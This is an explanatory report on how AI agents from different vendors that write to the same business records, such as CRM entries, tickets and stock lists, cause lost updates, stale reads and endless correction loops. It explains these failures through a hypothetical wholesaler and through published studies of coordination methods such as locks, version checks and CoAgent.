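# Feedback loops between different vendors' agents acting on shared business records

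## How do agents that do not know of each other come to share the same records?

Companies increasingly let software agents from several vendors read and change the same business data. An agent here is software that reads data, decides what to do and acts without a person approving each step. Some agents use a language model and others follow fixed rules. When two agents can change the same customer entry or support ticket, they can form a feedback loop, in which one agent's change prompts the other to act, and that action prompts the first to act again. This can happen even if neither program has a fault and neither vendor knows that the other's product is there.

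Repricing bots in online shops, automated traders on stock exchanges and Wikipedia's editing bots have all reacted to one another through shared data, and there are long records of how they did so. Business agents are newer and much less documented.

### Records, platforms and the agent's cycle

A shared record is a database row, ticket, calendar entry or similar item that more than one agent can read and write. The record platform is the system that stores such records and accepts or refuses each write. A typical one is the customer relationship management system, or CRM, which holds a company's customers, contacts and deals. Many firms treat the CRM as their "system of record", the version of the facts to which every other system defers. Ramzipoor (2026), in *Your CRM single source of truth may be lying to AI*, points out that sales and service staff learned to doubt this version and to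 look elsewhere when something seemed off, whereas an AI agent takes the entry at face value. (Ramzipoor writes for ServiceNow, which sells a platform of its own.)

An agent follows the same steps each time it works on a record. The first is a trigger, usually a change notice or a timer. *Change Data Capture*, a documentation page from the large CRM vendor Salesforce, explains that the platform publishes a change notice, called an event, in near real time whenever someone creates, updates or deletes a record, and that outside systems can subscribe to these events. An agent on a timer checks the platform at fixed intervals instead. If it runs every 15 minutes, it checks 96 times a day and, if changes arrive at random moments, notices each one seven and a half minutes late on average.

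After receiving a notice, the agent reads the record and decides what to do. Applying a rule may take milliseconds, while a language model's reasoning may take a minute. The agent then changes the record, normally through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program uses to operate another. The platform sends a notice of that change to every subscriber. Two agents can therefore react to each other through the platform's ordinary notices, without a direct connection.

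Platform vendors have been making this easier. In April 2026 Salesforce announced Headless 360, which opens its platform's main functions to outside agents through APIs, typed commands or the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. Salesforce's marketplace lists more than 1,000 agents, tools and connectors from partners such as Google, Docusign and Notion.

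### A wholesaler with seven vendors

A hypothetical catering equipment wholesaler with 400 employees keeps a customer database, a support ticket queue, a stock list and staff calendars. Seven agents work on these records, each from a different vendor.

| Shared records | Agents with write access | What each one writes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Sales agent | Lead status, short company name, next contact date |
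| | Data-cleaning agent | Corrected names, addresses and phone numbers |
| | Support agent | A "do not contact" mark while a complaint is open |
| Ticket queue | Support agent | Replies, priority, closure |
| | Routing agent | The team and person responsible |
| Stock list | Purchasing agent | Reorder quantity, expected delivery date |
| | Web-shop agent | Reserved units, demand forecast |
| Calendars | Sales agent | Customer meetings |
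| | Scheduling agent | New times for meetings that clash |

Three vendors' agents write to the wholesaler's customer database, though nobody there decided that all three should. The head of sales bought the sales agent, the marketing team wanted cleaner addresses, and customer service needed help with its backlog. Set-up for each product included a request for write access, which an administrator granted.

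Companies do seem to buy agents separately, without an overall plan. TechRadar's *How to solve agent sprawl*, an August 2026 opinion piece by Derek Thompson of Workato, describes sales, development and marketing departments each adopting their own agents, with no one responsible for all of them. Workato sells software for coordinating agents, so Thompson has a commercial interest in presenting this as a problem. But SaaStr, which buys agents, gives a similar account. It runs conferences for the business-software trade and has three human staff and more than 20 agents. SaaStr's *We use 1 CRM but we use 4 AI sales agents* reports that four sales agents from four vendors (Agentforce, Artisan, Qualified and Monaco) work with one Salesforce database at the same time, and that their jobs partly overlap. The company did not plan this arrangement, which it says "happened organically."

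SaaStr is the nearest real counterpart to the wholesaler, and its published accounts show how its agents come to share records. SaaStr's *The agent orchestration problem* describes a web of automatic triggers, with more than 1,000 actions a day running through the linking service Zapier alone, in which every agent eventually sends its data back to Salesforce. When a salesperson finishes a call, a call-recording agent, Momentum, creates any new contacts in the database. Other agents can then act on those contacts. Agentforce may try to revive a stalled deal, or Artisan may add the person to a campaign to win back lost customers. In its customer success story about SaaStr, Salesforce calls its database the shared memory of nearly 20 agents.

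The people in charge of a system can fail to notice how much data is being written to it. In a later instalment, SaaStr reported that its Salesforce data had grown from about 5 to about 40 gigabytes in roughly 30 days, some 21 million records, with 99% of the writing done through the API. The staff had not logged in all week and learned of the growth when Salesforce flagged the overage. SaaStr had moved its marketing data into the system a few weeks earlier, which may account for part of the jump.

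All this is direct evidence that agents from different vendors share records, but not that their changes conflict. SaaStr's *We have 30 AI agents in production* (2026) lists the five worst problems of running so many agents, and agents overwriting each other's changes is not among them.

### Why the agents are blind to each other

When a company buys agents from different vendors, each vendor logs its own agent's actions and shows them on its own dashboard. SaaStr's staff check four dashboards for the four sales agents, and when the company ran a ticket promotion, they had to brief five agents by hand because, as SaaStr puts it, "they don't talk to each other." A person who opens all four dashboards can piece together what happened to one customer, but an agent can't do this unless someone has given it access to the other vendors' logs. People often lack a full view too. In a survey of 1,100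 IT and security decision-makers, 84% said they could see how AI systems reach their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*).

The platform often cannot tell agents apart by the account they log in with, because several agents share one. A service account is a login meant for programs, and an administrator in a hurry may give the same one to several products. In the survey reported in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), where respondents could choose several answers, 43% of organisations said their agents use shared or generic service accounts, 31% said agents act under a human user's identity, and 36% said they give an agent its own identity. Only 32% said they could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. According to Cloud Security Alliance's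 *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 228 IT and security professionals responded, and Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

A much larger survey, by a company with a different product to sell, points the same way. Postman, which makes tools for working with APIs, asked nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives about agents. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that three in ten let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program, and about a third give each agent its own identity. Among companies that design their APIs before the software around them, and that keep better lists of their agents, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that do not work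 that way at all. The first group also runs more agents, which probably explains the gap.

Suppose the wholesaler's sales agent and data-cleaning agent share a login. The sales agent checks who last changed a customer's entry and finds its own account name, although the other agent made the change. Separate logins would remove that confusion, but an agent still couldn't see every other agent using the record. According to Salesforce's *System Fields*, a standard record stores who created it and when, and who last modified it and when. If three agents change an entry within an hour, only the last one's name remains in the last-modified field. Another field shows when the current user last viewed the record, so an agent can learn when it last looked but not when anyone else did. None of these fields identifies the other agents that are watching the record or about to act on it. Platforms can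 keep fuller histories of changes, but those list only the agents that have already changed the record.

### How many agents and vendors

Nearly all the figures on deployment come from companies that sell agents or products for managing them. The figures agree that running several agents is normal, at least in large firms, but they differ on most other points.

In Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026), 1,050 IT leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees reported an average of 12 agents. On average, 36% of those agents were ready-made, 34% were part of larger platforms and 30% were built in-house. Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, surveyed over 1,500 IT decision-makers and reported 28 agents per business among those that had deployed any. A gap that wide suggests that respondents counted different things, with some including every automated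 assistant and others only programs that act alone.

Vendor counts are rarer. *Elusive threats, elastic defense*, published by the IBM Institute for Business Value in March 2026, reports a survey of 1,000 executives by IBM and Palo Alto Networks. The executives' organisations used an average of 27 AI products from 10 vendors. Many of those products are not agents, and the organisations are very large, with average revenue of about $17 billion. IBM and Palo Alto Networks also sell combined security platforms, so they benefit if customers seem to have too many suppliers. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports a small survey of 107 enterprises by the trade publication VentureBeat. It found that 85% used two or more tools for building and running agents, and the median enterprise used three. Of the enterprises surveyed, 70% used Microsoft's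 tools, 68% used OpenAI's and 47% used Anthropic's.

Many organisations could not say exactly how many agents they run. Fewer than a quarter of the respondents in Postman's survey keep a list of their agents. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found in a survey for Token Security, another agent security vendor, that 82% of organisations had unknown agents running in their systems.

None of these numbers measures how many records agents from two vendors can both change, which is the quantity that matters here. Salesforce's survey comes closest, but its evidence is mixed. Half of the agents worked in isolation rather than as part of a connected system, which is how agents end up unaware of each other. But the average enterprise had 957 applications and had linked only 27% of them, so many of those isolated agents may use separate data and never touch the same records. Agents are most likely to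 share records on the few platforms that a whole company uses, such as the CRM and the ticket queue.

### Three failures

Agents that share records without knowing it can go wrong in three ways.

A **write conflict** is a wrong result caused by the timing of two agents' reads and writes. At the wholesaler, the sales agent reads a customer's entry, the support agent marks it "do not contact", and the sales agent then saves its older copy, which erases the mark.

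An **oscillation** is a feedback loop in which a record keeps returning to earlier values. The data-cleaning agent changes "Northgate" to the registered name "Northgate Catering Ltd", the sales agent shortens it again for use in emails, and the two names alternate for as long as both agents run.

An **amplification** is a feedback loop in which a value, or the number of actions, grows with each round. If the purchasing agent always orders 10% more than the forecast, and the web-shop agent uses the latest order as its new forecast, a forecast of 100 units becomes 110, then 121, then 133, without any new customers.

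A write conflict can happen just once, though the damage may stay in the record for months. Oscillation and amplification happen only when each agent repeatedly responds to the other's writes.

In August 2026 James Robinson, chief information security officer of the security company Netskope, asked what would happen when six agents responded to one security incident at the same time. In his example, described in *Cybersecurity Agent Collisions Are Coming And Could Be ‘Very Ugly’* (Alspach, 2026), an employee reports a suspicious email and six agents all contact the same analyst to offer help. Robinson was making a forecast. He described no case in which this had happened, and did not say that the six agents would come from different vendors. The six offers would only be duplicates, but they would turn into a loop if each agent's message triggered the other five. Robinson's suggested remedy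 fits agents that do not know of each other. He thinks they may need a way to notice that another agent has already claimed an incident, similar to how computers on early Ethernet networks detected when two of them were transmitting at once.

Two other people in the same article were more relaxed. Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture said that the system which already oversees human analysts can break ties between agents and decide whose action takes precedence. Khiro Mishra, who runs the security firm Shieldient, avoids overlap by giving each agent a very narrow job. Both were describing a different situation, since their remedies work when one party has authority over all the agents. A developer who builds five agents as a team knows every one of them, and can give them a common log, divide the work among them and add a coordinator, a program that hands out tasks and settles disputes.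 Such teams still fail at times.

At the wholesaler, no vendor is in that position. The vendor of the sales agent cannot narrow the data-cleaning agent's job and may never learn that it exists. Only the wholesaler, or the platform that stores its records, deals with all seven products. At SaaStr, a person coordinates the agents by sorting the contact lists by hand. Contacts already in Salesforce go to Agentforce, contacts not yet there go to Artisan, and visitors to the event website go to Qualified. The rule is sensible, but the agents can change whether a contact is in Salesforce. When Momentum adds one of Artisan's contacts after a call, the rule now assigns that person to Agentforce, but Artisan's list stays the same until somebody updates it.

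## What goes wrong when two agents change the same record at the same time?

The wholesaler's "do not contact" mark disappeared because the sales agent saved an old copy of the customer's record. The trace below shows when each step happened. Many record platforms give each record a version number that goes up with every save, so the number identifies which state of the record each agent has read.

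| Time | Action | Northgate's entry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Sales agent reads the entry and starts planning a follow-up | Version 17: contact allowed, next call 3 June |
| 09:00:05 | Support agent reads the entry | Version 17, unchanged |
| 09:00:12 | Support agent saves its mark | Version 18: do not contact, next call 3 June |
| 09:00:40 | Sales agent saves its copy with a new call date | Version 19: contact allowed, next call 10 June |

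From 09:00:12 the sales agent relies on a stale read, a value that another party has since changed. Its save at 09:00:40 is based on that older data and erases the support agent's change without an error message, which is called a lost update. Either fault can occur without the other. If the sales agent had sent the platform only the call date, the mark would have survived, but the agent would still have scheduled a call to a customer whom nobody should phone.

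Agents can also break a rule that covers several records, even when neither overwrites the other's change. Suppose one of the wholesaler's two showroom advisers, Ana and Ben, has to be free every afternoon, and on Thursday both are. The sales agent checks both calendars and books Ana for a customer meeting that afternoon. At the same moment, the scheduling agent checks both calendars and moves another meeting into Ben's afternoon. Either change alone would have followed the rule, but together they leave neither adviser free.

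Programmers who run several coding agents have met such conflicts. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes two copies of the coding agent Claude Code that each created a database change numbered 267. The two files had the same name but different contents, and the second silently replaced the first. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reproduces a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own test. In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry where each save replaced the previous one, and silent overwrites occurred in all 20 trials. The set-up had no means of preventing overwrites, so the trials show that the failure is silent but don't measure how common it is. None of these cases involves business agents from different vendors.

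### Thinking time

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that many failures researchers blame on poor communication between agents are really conflicts over shared data. They stress that a model may reason for seconds or minutes before a write that takes milliseconds, which gives other writers far more time to change the data the agent has read.

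Suppose staff and other agents change a busy customer's record six times an hour, at random moments. Changes then come 600 seconds apart on average, and the chance of at least one during the T seconds between reading the record and saving it is 1 − e^(−T/600). For the sales agent, which reasons for 40 seconds, that chance is about 6.5%, so at 500 saves a day, about 32 would be based on out-of-date data. For a fixed-rule program that needs 10 milliseconds, it is about one in 60,000, or one save every four months at the same daily volume.

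How often stale reads occur depends heavily on the task. In 300 test sessions with the model GPT-4o, Khan found that they affected 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on which of three tasks the agents had. Khan engineered the two extremes, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often stale reads occur in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues make a broader claim, attributing whole categories of failure from earlier studies to conflicts, including the 36.9% that one study classed as misalignment between agents. This claim is also hard to check, because some of those failures may have had other causes.

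### Two successful agents and a wrong result

Database engineers judge concurrent work by serializability, which requires the result to be the same as if the agents had run one after another in some order. If the support agent had gone first with Northgate's entry, the sales agent would have seen the mark and planned no call. If the sales agent had gone first, the support agent would have added its mark to the new version. The mark survives in both orders but was lost in the trace, so the outcome is not serializable.

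*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler failure, in which neither agent overwrote the other's work. The agents worked on a live installation of Kubernetes, a system that runs software services on a group of computers. A faulty update had left several services running the wrong program image (the packaged software for a service). Agent A had to find and repair those services, while Agent B had to prepare a canary for a service named geo. A canary is a trial copy that takes a small share of live traffic before a release.

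Agent A listed the services and found three with a faulty image, including geo. At 4.5 seconds, agent B read geo's image, which was still faulty, and at 6.1 seconds it created a canary from it. At 8.2 seconds, agent A repaired the three services on its list, but the list didn't include the canary because agent A had made it before the canary existed. Both agents reported success, although the canary still had the faulty image.

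This result could not have occurred if the agents had run one after the other. If agent A had run first, agent B would have copied a repaired image. If agent B had run first, agent A would have found a fourth faulty service, the canary. The error would have stayed hidden until the next release, because the canary received no traffic before then.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that "no stronger model would act differently", since every step was correct when the agent took it. This is convincing for the individual writes but less so for agent A's final check. That check listed the new canary, but the agent judged it to be outside the incident. A more thorough model might have looked at the canary's image.

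The fault came from what the agents read, so the common precaution of giving each agent separate things to write would not have helped here. Their writes were already separate, since agent A changed only existing services and agent B only created a new one. Likewise, field ownership, a rule that only one named writer may change a given field, prevents lost updates but not stale reads.

In Khan's test, four agents planned a data system together. Each agent read all four components' records but wrote only its own. Of 639 saves, 590 were based on an outdated version of another agent's component. When Khan's S-Bus software checked every record an agent had read, it refused saves based on outdated versions, and none of the 638 saves it accepted was based on one.

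Many of those stale reads may have been harmless, but Khan did not measure whether the resulting plans were worse. In a separate 600-trial experiment, where each agent again had its own record, a language model judge rated every result coherent, with or without the check. Khan did not compare the judge's ratings with human ones.

### Locks and version checks

The standard way to reserve records with locks is two-phase locking, in which an agent takes a shared lock on whatever it reads and an exclusive lock on whatever it changes, and keeps them all until it has finished. Several agents can hold shared locks on one record, but an agent gets the exclusive lock only when no other agent holds a lock on that record. With Northgate's entry, both agents would hold a shared lock after reading and ask for the exclusive lock, and each would wait for the other to release its shared lock. The platform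 has to cancel one agent's work to end this deadlock.

Locks also make everyone else wait while one agent's model runs. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, where agents claimed tasks through a shared file with a lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Some failed to release the lock, and others changed the file without acquiring the lock. According to a second account from Cursor, "more prompting didn't help."

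With a version check, every agent can work, and the platform looks for a conflict only when an agent saves. The sales agent would tell the platform to accept its save only if the entry is still at version 17. At 09:00:40 the entry is at version 18, so the platform would refuse the save. The agent would then read the entry again, find the mark and drop the call. The platform has to compare versions and save in a single step, or another change could happen in between.

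Some business platforms already offer this. Twilio, which sells communications services to developers, returns a version tag with certain records, and a caller can make its change conditional on that tag. Zendesk, a vendor of ticketing systems, returns an error when requests try to change the same item at the same time, and has optional settings to protect tickets from colliding updates. A Zendesk help page lists outside services, installed apps and automations among the common reasons a support worker's update fails. This is direct evidence that programs collide with people on real tickets, but not that AI agents collide with each other.

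A plain version check can also block an action after a harmless change. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a PostgreSQL database by making other changes between an agent's read and its save. When the other change did not affect whether the planned action was safe, the version check still blocked the action 80% of the time, though that share depends on the mix of cases tested. The study also tested conditions on the facts that mattered. For the wholesaler, such a condition might be "save only if contact is still allowed". These conditions blocked no harmless cases and let through no unsafe ones of the kinds they covered.

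These conditions work only if someone thinks of every relevant fact in advance. When Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their conditions did not mention, the unsafe action went through every time. The version check caught three of the five but missed the two in which the important change was in a different record. It would miss the double booking of Ana and Ben for the same reason, since neither calendar changed between an agent reading it and saving it. To catch such cases, the platform has to check every record the agent relied on, or make both agents take the same lock before they read the records.

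For a version check to work well with language models, software has to record the version number when the agent reads the record. When Zheng and colleagues let the models write the number themselves, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, because a model sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version. When software recorded it, none did. The wording of the refusal also matters. When small open models were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy, they tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases. That fell to 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and gave the current value.

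### A comparison on ten workloads

Lyu and colleagues compared locks, optimistic retry and their own method on ten pairs of tasks. Under optimistic retry, an agent works without locks and restarts its task if a check finds a conflict. Half the tasks came from a simulated office with customer records, calendars and email, and half from Kubernetes repair work. The original tasks did not conflict, so the researchers wrote a conflicting task to pair with each one. They ran every pair ten times under each method.

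| Method | Average speed (one agent after the other = 1) | Canary task | Canary's final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 1 | 50.2 seconds | Correct |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 seconds | Wrong |
| Locks | 1.04 | 53.1 seconds | Correct |
| Optimistic retry | 0.93 | 63.7 seconds | Correct |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 seconds | Correct |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. That figure shows how badly things go when tasks clash and doesn't estimate how often they do. With locks, agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial, and the restarts used up nearly all the time saved by working in parallel. Under optimistic retry, agents restarted an average of 0.95 times per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. In the canary task, agent B began by reading the state of every service, so each of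 agent A's repairs counted as a conflict. Agent B discarded about 32 seconds of work even though only one field was wrong.

Others have found that locks add more overhead than optimistic methods. In Khan's tests, locks raised token use by up to 1.6 times with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times with Claude, while an optimistic method added about 8% on one task and caused no clear increase on the others. Lin found version checks simpler and sturdier than locks. Optimistic methods do worst when conflicts are frequent, and Lyu and colleagues chose their pairs to conflict, which probably explains most of the difference in findings.

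### CoAgent's notices and undo steps

CoAgent tells an agent about a conflict and leaves the repair to the agent's language model, instead of blocking the agent or making it start again. It is middleware, a layer of software between the agents and the systems they use, and every action passes through it. Each tool comes with a declaration of what it reads and writes. CoAgent gives the agents a fixed order before they start, and the final result has to match what they would have produced by running in that order.

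If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later-ranked agent of the new value. That agent judges whether its plan depended on the old value and corrects only the affected steps. In the canary task, agent B learned that geo's image had changed, read it again and replaced the image in the canary. It finished the correction 6.4 seconds after agent A's change, compared with about 29 seconds under optimistic retry.

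Notices go only from earlier-ranked agents to later ones. Lyu and colleagues explain why with an example in which one agent sets x to half of y and the other sets y to half of x. Suppose both numbers start at 16. The first agent sets x to 8, and the second, when notified, sets y to 4. If the first agent were then notified of that change, it would set x to 2, the second would set y to 1, and the corrections would never end. The coordination system itself would have created a feedback loop. With a fixed order, the first agent receives no notice from the second, and the numbers stay at 8 and 4.

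When an earlier-ranked agent needs to change a record that a later-ranked agent has already changed, CoAgent undoes the later-ranked agent's change, makes the earlier-ranked agent's change, and then reapplies the change it undid. Each tool registers an undo step in advance and, before it acts, saves whatever that step will need. For example, a tool that deletes a database first makes a copy. CoAgent delays actions that have no undo step, such as sending an email or making a payment, until all earlier-ranked agents have finished.

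The method used 1.15 times as many tokens as running the agents one after the other, and its results were correct almost as often, within about 5%. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. The office tasks in the test resemble the wholesaler's work, but each trial had only two agents, and the researchers ran both.

### Merging instead of refusing

Some systems accept both changes and combine them, which works well when the changes can be summed. Suppose the stock list shows 40 ovens, and two agents reserve 3 and 5. If each agent saves a new total, the list ends at 37 or 35, depending on which saves last. If each sends a subtraction instead, the list ends at 32 in either order. Conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, apply a similar idea to text and lists by turning every edit into a small operation that the software can combine with others.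 Monperrus recommends them for files that a person and a coding agent edit at the same time.

Merging cannot settle a contradiction, however, such as "contact allowed" and "do not contact", which have no sensible combination. It also cannot protect a rule such as "never promise more than we have". With 6 ovens in stock, the same two reservations leave −2. Yang and colleagues make the general point that CRDTs can leave all the copies identical but wrong.

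A language model could merge the changes by meaning, but the result may differ from one run to the next. Khan gave a model 45 pairs of conflicting edits and ran each merge twice. In two thirds of the pairs, the two results had less than 60% of their words in common. This measure somewhat overstates the problem, since different words can mean the same thing, but a company would struggle to audit a customer record that came out differently each time.

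Keeping every agent's contribution can make a record worse. When Khan had four agents write to a shared document, version checks with retries preserved more of their work, but the judging model found contradictions in all 90 final documents, compared with 77 of 90 without the checks.

### Whether better models would be enough

Yang and colleagues argue against relying on sufficiently capable models to resolve conflicts themselves. They say conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the models are. Negotiation in plain language also uses tokens, and engineers cannot inspect or correct behavior that exists only inside a model.

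Cursor's experience partly supports the opposing view. Lin reports that hundreds of agents worked on one codebase with few conflicts, and that Cursor removed a special role for resolving conflicts because the ordinary agents could resolve them. But those agents pushed their work to a shared branch of a version control system. Such systems normally reject a push from an outdated copy, so the agents were resolving conflicts that other software had already detected.

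Agents do not always handle conflicting edits well. Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* describes an early version of a shared wiki at the database company Chroma, where agents encountered conflicts through the version control system Git. Agents abandoned eight updates, only one of which was unnecessary. Chroma now locks each page while an agent works on it. If it has to interrupt an agent, it keeps the edits already made, because repeating minutes of reasoning is more wasteful than leaving a valid edit in place.

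An agent could also protect itself by reading a record again just before saving, a step that a vendor can add without anyone's help. Zheng and colleagues tested this under heavy traffic, with ordinary code doing the second check, and unsafe changes fell from as many as 66% of attempts to at most 0.2%. But a record can still change in the short gap between the second check and the save. When the researchers deliberately made a change in that gap, the second check was no better than none. If a language model has to think again about what it has just read, the gap grows back to seconds.

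Better models should therefore help most with repairing conflicts that have already been detected. Nothing in the Northgate trace reveals the conflict, so even a more capable sales agent would have erased the mark if it saved its copy at 09:00:40.

### What separate vendors can use

CoAgent requires every agent action to pass through one layer of software, which also stores the undo steps and ranks the agents before they start. S-Bus similarly requires all reads and writes to go through one service, because it logs each agent's reads to work out what the agent has relied on. The agents also have to identify themselves honestly. Khan notes that the guarantee does not automatically extend across two such systems. The wholesaler's seven vendors have no shared layer of this kind.

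The record platform could do part of the job, because it receives requests from all seven. It could log which entries each login has read and check them all when that login saves something. But if two agents share a login, the platform would mix up their reads.

A version check requires much less. The platform keeps the number and refuses outdated saves, and no vendor needs to know that the others exist. But the check has to cover every writer. If only the support agent sends a version number, it cannot overwrite the sales agent's work, but the sales agent can still erase the "do not contact" mark. Each vendor's software also has to send the number correctly. In *Please, please please*, a post on Zendesk's user forum, CJ95 (2022) complained that Zendesk's protection against colliding updates did not work through one of the company's own code libraries. One user's complaint is weak evidence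 of a wider problem, but an optional check can fail even when the record's owner has done nothing wrong.

Even if every vendor uses the check, it only prevents agents from saving over changes they have not seen. Two agents that always read the latest version first can still keep reversing each other's changes forever.

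## When do two agents keep undoing each other's changes?

Suppose the wholesaler lets two agents set ticket priorities. Its support agent gives High priority to every ticket from a customer with a service contract. Its routing agent gives Normal priority to every ticket that doesn't report an outage, to keep High free for emergencies. Northgate, which has a contract, opens a ticket asking for a copy of an invoice. Both agents use version checks, and each takes 30 seconds to respond to the other's change.

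| Time | Action | Ticket afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Support agent reads version 1 and saves High | Version 2: High |
| 10:00:30 | Routing agent reads version 2 and saves Normal | Version 3: Normal |
| 10:01:00 | Support agent reads version 3 and saves High | Version 4: High |
| 10:01:30 | Routing agent reads version 4 and saves Normal | Version 5: Normal |

The platform accepts every save because each agent reads the newest version before writing. At one write every 30 seconds, the ticket changes 2,880 times a day. If the duty manager gets a text message whenever a ticket becomes High, that is 1,440 messages a day about one invoice.

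In Khan's definition of a race, two agents read the same version of a record and both save changes based on it without rereading it. The ticket loop isn't a race by this definition, and it is even serializable, because the agents ran one after another. Yang and colleagues require more. An agent's observations must still be valid when it acts, as they are here, but the combined effects of all the agents' actions must also be compatible, and a version number can't show whether two agents have compatible aims.

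### Values that both agents accept

Whether a loop forms depends on which values each agent leaves alone. For the two ticket agents, there are four cases.

| Ticket | Support agent accepts | Routing agent accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, outage | High | Any priority | Settles at High |
| Contract, no outage | High | Normal | Never settles |
| No contract, outage | Any priority | Any priority | Stays as it is |
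| No contract, no outage | Any priority | Normal | Settles at Normal |

A record can settle only at a value that every agent accepts. If two agents have no acceptable value in common, they keep changing the record until someone stops one of them or changes its rules. Only tickets from contract customers without an outage cause this conflict, so a short trial can easily miss it. If one ticket in 50 is of this kind, a trial with 50 tickets has a 36% chance of including none.

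Two agents can keep undoing each other's changes even when there is a value they both accept. Suppose a ticket's priority can be 1, 2 or 3. One agent accepts 1 or 2 and changes 3 to 1. The other accepts 2 or 3 and changes 1 to 3. A ticket that starts at 1 goes to 3, back to 1 and so on, although both agents would accept 2. If each agent writes the same value every time it makes a change, the record settles from every starting point only if at least one of them writes a value the other accepts. In this example, the loop would end if either agent changed the priority to the nearest value it accepts, which is 2 for both.

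Testing agents in pairs can miss a loop that involves three or more of them. If three agents accept the values {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, every pair has a value in common, but no value suits all three. The wholesaler's seven agents form 21 pairs, and all 21 could pass while the full group still had a loop.

Kubernetes, the system in the canary example, relies heavily on programs that correct shared data in this way. A Kubernetes controller watches a set of objects and acts whenever their actual state differs from the desired one. According to *Cache-Consistent Dynamic Load Balancing for Kubernetes Controllers* (2026), repeating this cycle brings the whole system to the desired state. That works only if the controllers' desired states are compatible. *Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2023) points out that controllers share no goal for the system as a whole, and that several teams with different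 aims may configure them.

Liu and colleagues collected 16 failures that came from such interactions, drawing on user reports, conference talks and official documentation. In one case, an administrator wanted copies of a program spread evenly across individual machines and across machine types. No layout on that system could satisfy both rules. The scheduler, which places the copies, treated the rules as preferences and accepted an uneven layout. The descheduler, which removes badly placed copies, treated them as strict and removed some copies. A third controller replaced the missing copies, the scheduler placed the new ones, and the cycle repeated.

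The *Kivi* paper's checking tool, also called Kivi, searches through the possible orders in which controllers can act. It found this loop with three machines and six copies, and a different loop with one machine and one copy. Fixed-rule controllers within one software system are only an analogy for business agents from separate vendors, but these cases show that two or three correct programs are enough to create a loop. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* advises anyone adding a program that modifies objects to consider which other components might conflict with it, which would be hard for a company that keeps no list of its agents.

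Two agents can keep reassigning a ticket to each other's teams, just as they can keep changing its priority back and forth. tianpan.co's *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug* gives the example of a customer who was charged for support they never received and wants their access restored. The support agent notices the charge and passes the request to billing. The billing agent notices the access problem and passes it back. Each agent's dashboard shows a successful transfer, and both agents pass their own tests because the test questions clearly belong to one team or the other. The article also mentions a loop that cost $47,000, but it doesn't name the company or give a source for the figure.

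### Overcorrection

Two agents can also form a loop when they have the same target. Suppose the wholesaler has bought a second purchasing agent from another vendor, and both agents can order ovens or return surplus ones to keep 100 in stock. The stock is at 60 when both check it at the same moment, so each orders the missing 40 and the stock rises to 140. At the next check, each finds 40 too many and returns 40, which brings the stock back to 60.

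Let e(t) be the shortfall at check t, meaning the target minus the stock. A surplus counts as a negative shortfall. Suppose n agents each correct a fraction k of the shortfall at once, and all their corrections arrive before the next check. Each agent adds k × e(t) ovens, so together they add nk × e(t). The new shortfall is

e(t+1) = e(t) − nk × e(t) = (1 − nk) × e(t)

The loop gain is the factor by which one full round of a loop multiplies a change, and here it is 1 − nk. When two agents each correct the whole shortfall, the gain is 1 − 2 = −1. The shortfall keeps its size but changes sign each round, so 40 too few becomes 40 too many, then 40 too few again.

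The result depends on nk, the total correction. When nk is below 1, the stock approaches the target from one side. At 1, it reaches the target in a single round. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the last. At 2, the swings repeat forever, and above 2 they grow. The table shows the stock at four successive checks, rounded to whole ovens.

| Agents | Fraction each corrects | Loop gain | Stock | Outcome |
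|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 60, 100, 100, 100 | Settles in one round |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 60, 140, 60, 140 | Repeats |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 60, 92, 98, 100 | Settles |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 60, 124, 86, 109 | Swings, then settles |
| 3 | 0.8 | −1.4 | 60, 156, 22, 210 | Grows |

A vendor that tests its agent alone sees only the rows with one agent. In that test, an agent that corrects the whole shortfall does as well as possible, reaching the target in one round, but it swings forever beside a second agent of the same kind. An agent acting alone settles if the fraction of the shortfall it corrects is below 2, but when seven agents act at once, each has to stay below 2/7, or about 0.29. The vendor can't pick a safe fraction without knowing how many other agents there will be. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies endless loops inside agents that run on large language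 models. A developer can look for those loops in its own product, but the purchasing agents' loop exists only at the customer's site.

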